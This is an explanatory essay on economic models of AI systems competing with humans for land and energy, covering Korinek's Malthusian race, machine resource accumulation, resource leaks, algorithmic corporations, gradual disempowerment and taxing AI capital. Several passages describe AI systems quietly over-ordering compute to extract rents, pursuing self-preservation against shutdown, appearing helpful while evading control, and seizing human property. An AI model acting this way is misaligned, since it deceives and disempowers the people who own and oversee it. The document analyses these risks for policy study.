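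Humans could also lose the race through lower fertility. Korinek and Stiglitz observe that humans could decline without starving if more people decided that they could not afford the space and education they want for their children, and had too few to replace themselves. In the model, subsistence absorption would then mean the income at which people choose to have enough children to replace themselves. That income may be far above what they need to survive and may rise with the price of housing. A shrinking population would be weak evidence of a Malthusian race, because people also have fewer children for reasons unrelated to machines.

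### Signs of a race in the national accounts

Korinek ended his January 2018 talk by saying that a renewed Malthusian race "may already be happening", and cited labor's falling share of income as one sign. But that share also falls in the optimistic models, including Trammell's example in which wages rise more than fivefold, so its fall is not evidence for either side. A rising share of income for the owners of natural resources would be better evidence, and Trammell and Korinek see no appreciable rise. This is evidence against a race over land and energy so far, but it does not rule one out later, because Korinek and Stiglitz expect AI to put only modest pressure on scarce resources at first.

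In Korinek's accounts for 2018, the 18 percent of gross domestic product assigned to machines came to $3.6 trillion. The income side of the same accounts shows $3.3 trillion of wear and tear on existing capital. Most of what Korinek counted as machine absorption was thus about the amount needed to keep the stock of machines and buildings from shrinking. (The comparison is rough, since the figure for wear and tear includes public property such as roads.)

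Investment has since shifted toward computing. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 percent, and consumer spending at 3.8 percent. The economy grew at 4.3 percent, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026).

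If everything in Korinek's 18 percent machine share had grown as fast as business investment, the share would have risen by less than half a percentage point in a single quarter. Five years at that pace would take it above 25 percent of the economy. But the boom started from a low base. Trammell and Korinek put spending on information processing equipment at less than 2 percent of American output in 2024.

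Housing investment fell at an annual rate of 3.3 percent in the same quarter, and Rainey reports that data centers displaced home building, which is a more direct sign of competition. This shift would not show up in Korinek's accounts, because they count both new houses and new data centers as machine absorption. The machine share stays the same when builders switch from houses to data centers, even though people get fewer homes.

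Household electricity bills would also be worth examining, since homes and data centers draw on the same grid. National price figures are too broad to isolate the effect of data centers. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026) estimated that consumer prices rose at an annual rate of 5.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026, or 3.6 percent without food and energy, but the gap could reflect fuel or food prices as easily as demand from data centers. A data center could raise its neighbors' bills by competing with them for power, or lower them by sharing the fixed cost of the grid. A fair test would compare household electricity prices in places that gained many data centers with prices in similar places that did not.

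None of these figures shows machines absorbing resources for themselves. The profits from data centers belong to human shareholders, who can spend them as they choose. Korinek replied in his August 2018 synopsis by distinguishing property rights from who determines in practice where resources go. If the owners could no longer redirect the money, a data center's power bill would count as machines absorbing resources for themselves, but the national accounts would record the same bill either way.

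## Who would come to control the resources?

To crowd humans out, artificially intelligent agents (AIAs) would have to acquire land and energy, or at least gain control over what people still own. In his September 2018 slides for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Korinek lists several ways this could happen. AIAs might legally receive some property at the outset, or accumulate it because they are more productive or more patient than humans. They might also act outside the law, using superior intelligence to extract rents or taking resources by force.

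### Korinek's routes to machine control

Patient machines can gain control of resources even if every sale is voluntary. Suppose machines own 1 percent of a country's land, and land sells for 20 times its yearly rent. Human landowners spend all their rent, while machines spend a fifth of theirs and use the rest to buy more land. Machine holdings then grow by 4 percent a year and reach half the country in about a century. Each seller got a good bargain by their own standards because they preferred the money now, but later generations of humans inherit less land.

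Productivity would help machines gain control of resources less than it might seem, because at the human maximum they earn only their upkeep and have nothing to save. They could accumulate property from their pay only in the early phase, while they are still scarce.

An AI system could extract rents without committing an obvious crime. If it buys computing capacity for a company, for example, it could order slightly more than the work requires, and the owners might never notice. "Intelligence confers power," Korinek told the Darden School of Business, adding that humans own and control all resources and have so far been the most intelligent beings on the planet. This holds better between species than between people. Many landowners are not especially clever but keep their land because courts and police protect it, so machines would also have to outwit or take over those institutions.

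To explain why machines would seek resources, Korinek relied in his 2019 talk on *instrumental convergence*, a thesis he credited to Omohundro and Bostrom. It holds that a sufficiently intelligent entity, whatever its final goal, will pursue intermediate goals such as self-preservation, self-improvement and the accumulation of resources without limit, because they help with almost any goal. An AI that makes paperclips (Bostrom's example) and an AI that searches for a cure for cancer would both do better with more energy, and both would fail if someone switched them off. Korinek remarked that this behavior looks a lot like what living beings do. The thesis also supports his assumption that machines spend any surplus on growth, for which his January 2018 slides cite Omohundro alongside Malthus.

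The thesis establishes that resources are useful, but Korinek's argument needs more than that. A system whose task ends in a few days gains little from owning land. Natural selection might still make systems that acquire resources more common, whatever their goals are. Dan Hendrycks has argued along these lines, but *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical reply, finds his argument "not compelling as it stands". Much depends on who does the selecting. People currently choose which AI systems to run, and they could choose helpful ones, much as breeders chose tame dogs. But in Lo and Zhao's model, when people judge AI behavior imperfectly, harsh penalties can favor systems that merely appear helpful or that evade control.

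### Diverting resources that humans still own

Two formal models describe how AI systems could divert resources without owning them. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy that uses hardware and a fixed supply of electricity to produce consumer goods and more hardware. Software divides the output between the two. Each new machine carries a copy of the software that made it, occasionally with a small error, so software that diverts slightly more output to hardware makes more copies of itself.

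If buyers can read the software perfectly, they pay less for machines that favor their own reproduction, firms use those machines less, and the faulty software dies out. But if buyers see only a noisy signal of what each machine produces, small errors can persist. Suppose an error of size x gives a machine a reproductive advantage of x, while lower prices impose a penalty of 50x². An error of 10 percent brings a penalty five times the advantage, so it disappears. An error of 1 percent brings a penalty only half the advantage, so it spreads, and the next small error builds on it. However small the noise, the only stable outcome is that machines make only more machines and humans consume nothing.

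Humans own the firms and the electricity throughout, but they cannot monitor their machines well enough to collect the benefit. Ownership therefore secures them nothing here, whereas in Korinek's model owning the fixed factor secures the human maximum.

The stability result does not show how long the decline would take. The model also relies on market prices for all correction and includes no regulator that could ban a type of machine when consumer goods start to run short. Marginal Revolution's *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an economics blog post responding to an early draft, suggested adding rising costs, which would make it harder for machines to keep reproducing, or better contracts between humans and machines. It also raised the possibility that faulty machines would prey on other machines instead of on humans.

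Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, locate the weakness in the limited time people have for checking work. They define a resource leak, written here in simplified notation:

X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L

L is the amount of work AI agents do, s is the share humans can verify, and τ measures how closely the agents' aims match what people intended. If agents do 100 units of work, humans can verify 70 percent of it and τ is 0.9, the leak is 3 units. If the work grows to 1,000 units while s falls to 20 percent and τ to 0.8, the leak is 160 units. The leak competes with human consumption and investment for the economy's output, yet it looks like useful production. For example, a tutoring program might raise its satisfaction scores by giving students the answers, and the national accounts would record a successful service.

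The formula is only a definition, so the danger depends on whether τ and s fall. Catalini and colleagues expect pressure on both. Automating junior jobs removes the training that produces expert checkers, and firms may use AI to check AI even though both can miss the same errors. They also think that enough spending on training and verification could keep the leak small. They leave open whether the leak is a loss, because their measure of welfare gives AI consumption a weight between 0 and 1. AI counts as a parasite on the human economy if the weight is 0 and as humanity's successor if it is 1, in which case the leak is closer to an inheritance.

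### Should AI systems have property?

Hadfield and Koh (2025) write in *An Economy of AI Agents* that AI agents able to carry out long, complex tasks with little direct oversight may spread across the economy in the coming decade. Existing law mostly applies to the people who use these agents. An AI system has no rights under American law, so it cannot own land or a bank account in its own name, although it can manage property for a person or a company. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that Delaware law requires corporate directors to be natural persons. But a human director can still follow an AI's advice on every decision, so the rule does not guarantee human control.

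Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which identifiable humans would own and AI systems would run. An A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. Each of its actions would have to carry a secure digital certificate, so that a victim could trace the harm to a particular A-corp and its owners. The proposal turns instrumental convergence into an advantage. If AI systems need money and computing power for almost any goal, a court that can take these away has leverage over them.

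The same reasoning supports wider economic rights for AI. An AI that cannot own property or trade can pursue its own aims only by obeying or by taking things. If it owns property, it has something to lose in a conflict, and both sides gain from peaceful trade as long as humans have something to offer.

The Malthusian reply is that machines can still accumulate property in peacetime, and that the more they own, the less reason they have to keep the peace. In one version of the worked example, humans and machines each own half the land, and a machine is 100 times as productive as a person. Rent on human land comes to about a quarter of all output, while human labor earns less than 0.2 percent. If machines seized the human land, their population could grow from about 56 units to 100, and they would lose almost nothing by losing human labor. In this example, gains from trade therefore give machines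 very little reason to respect human property.

Machines might also respect human property because each wants protection from the others, and a general rule against theft would provide it. But they could instead adopt a rule that protects only machines. Human societies have often respected property among their own members while taking it from outsiders.

A-corps avoid part of this problem because their profits legally belong to humans, but the owners would still have to collect them. An A-corp that found reasons to reinvest more and pay out less would grow faster than its competitors. This is the problem Ely and Szentes describe, applied to corporations.

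### Gradual disempowerment

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, from January 2025, Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that humans could lose control of their institutions even if no machine seizes power. People have some influence over governments and companies through voting and consumer choice, and also because these institutions need them as taxpayers, officials and workers. Even a dictator needs soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could remove these needs one at a time. Firms that keep humans involved in every decision would lose business to faster rivals, and governments would automate for fear of falling behind others. A company that no longer needs workers could also spend its profits lobbying against the laws that protect them.

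The most useful historical comparison is with rentier states, which rely on income from oil or similar sources instead of taxing their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. Norway is an exception that remained a democracy after finding oil, but it still needs its citizens' work and taxes, so it does not show what would happen if a state needed neither.

In the milder outcome, people stay rich but lose their influence. In the worse one, they struggle to meet basic needs, partly because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. This second outcome overlaps with Korinek's, but he reaches it by a different argument.

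| | Korinek's Malthusian race | Gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Must AIs own anything? | They must receive income from the fixed factor, with or without legal title | No, they only have to take over work and decisions |
| What is scarce? | Land, energy or another fixed factor | Reasons for institutions to need people |
| What is the main harm? | Poverty and a shrinking population | Lost influence, which can lead to poverty |
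| Where does politics come in? | Outside the model, as a source of remedies | Inside the argument, as something AI changes |

Kulveit and colleagues say their argument generalizes earlier work, including Korinek's paper with Stiglitz. They do not cite Korinek's work on AIAs, so its similarity to their argument does not show that they drew on it.

One serious criticism is that people would have AI helping them too. If AI systems serve their users faithfully, citizens could ask them to watch politicians, explain new laws and warn of threats to their interests. Ordinary people would then have better advisers than most lobbyists have today, and little reason to give up control knowingly. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the overall result can be bad even if every system does what its user wants. A company's AI helps it lobby, and a ministry's AI helps it gain power. Anyone who holds back alone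 falls behind, so people might be unable to stop together even if they see the danger clearly.

This reply shows that obedient AI is not enough to protect human influence. It is less convincing as a prediction that all humans would lose out, because the people who direct the most powerful systems might stay in charge for a long time, which would be closer to oligarchy. But they might lose power too. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of the English landed aristocracy, which began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs.

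### Remedies and who would enforce them

One of Korinek's three policy options, a regular subsistence income, becomes easier to afford as machines improve, just as the share of land that humans need shrinks in the worked example. But people who live on this income gain nothing from further growth. Another option, property that only humans may hold, gives them rent that grows with the economy as long as they keep the property. The third, steering technology, could prevent some of the competition, for example by favoring inventions that need human labor or use less land. But someone has to predict which inventions those are, and other countries may not cooperate.

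Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, consider how a government could raise money if autonomous AI systems owned the capital and used a growing share of output for their own purposes. Taxes on wages and human consumption would then raise too little, so the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital. Korinek and Lockwood compare the problem to harvesting a growing tree, because taking more now leaves less to grow for later.

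In their simple case, an AI entity owns all capital and humans live entirely on the tax. Each year the government takes a share τ of what remains after the AI's own spending, and the rest becomes next year's capital. Human consumption in year t is therefore proportional to τ(1 − τ)^t. People value next year's welfare at β times this year's, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to their welfare. Adding up all future years, the government should choose the τ that maximizes

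ln τ + [β/(1 − β)] ln(1 − τ).

The first term is the gain from a larger share, and the second is the loss from slower growth. The best tax rate is τ = 1 − β, the rate at which humans discount the future. With β at 0.96, growth gets 24 times the weight of the immediate share, and the best tax rate is 4 percent.

If the capital would grow by 20 percent a year without the tax, a 4 percent tax reduces that growth to about 15 percent, and a 10 percent tax reduces it to 8 percent. The higher tax gives humans two and a half times as much at first, but after about 14 years the lower tax gives them more. The 4 percent tax takes nearly a quarter of the year's growth because it applies to the whole stock of capital, not just the year's profit.

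The 4 percent rate depends on the assumption about welfare. In Korinek and Lockwood's alternative calculation, where people are less willing to wait for consumption that will arrive when they are already much richer, the best rate is about 11 percent. Their harvesting model also leaves out land, though they add that governments could tax rents from fixed factors such as land at close to 100 percent. In Korinek's earlier model, a tax that passed all the rent on land to humans would put the economy at the human maximum even if machines owned the land. Such a tax would therefore address the Malthusian danger more directly than the 4 percent tax.

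Commenting on an earlier draft in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) says he thinks taxing capital will be fairly easy if humans still control AI. Most countries already do it, a little lost growth matters less amid abundance, and the tax could help people accept the system as legitimate. He is more worried about displaced workers, and would rather subsidize work that gives people meaning than rely on a universal basic income. He also asks why AI would "allow" humans to tax it at all if they do not control it. Korinek and Lockwood's formula for the best tax rate assumes that the government can collect the tax.

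Korinek's remedies face the same difficulty, since someone would have to pay the subsistence income and courts would have to defend the reserved property. Kulveit and colleagues add that redistribution could make the political problem worse. People have some leverage over a government that depends on their taxes, but if the government instead supported them with taxes on AI, it would have leverage over them.

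This is an argument for acting while people still have bargaining power. Korinek and Lockwood suggest public funds that invest in AI companies and policies that spread their ownership widely. A dividend is somewhat safer than a payment that politicians must renew every year, although shareholders also depend on courts. Early action would also need upkeep. In Lo and Zhao's model, AI behavior that people established through restrictions erodes after the restrictions are lifted, unless people keep giving more help to the AI systems that benefit them. Identifying those systems takes effort, and everyone shares the benefit, so each person has a reason to leave it to someone else.
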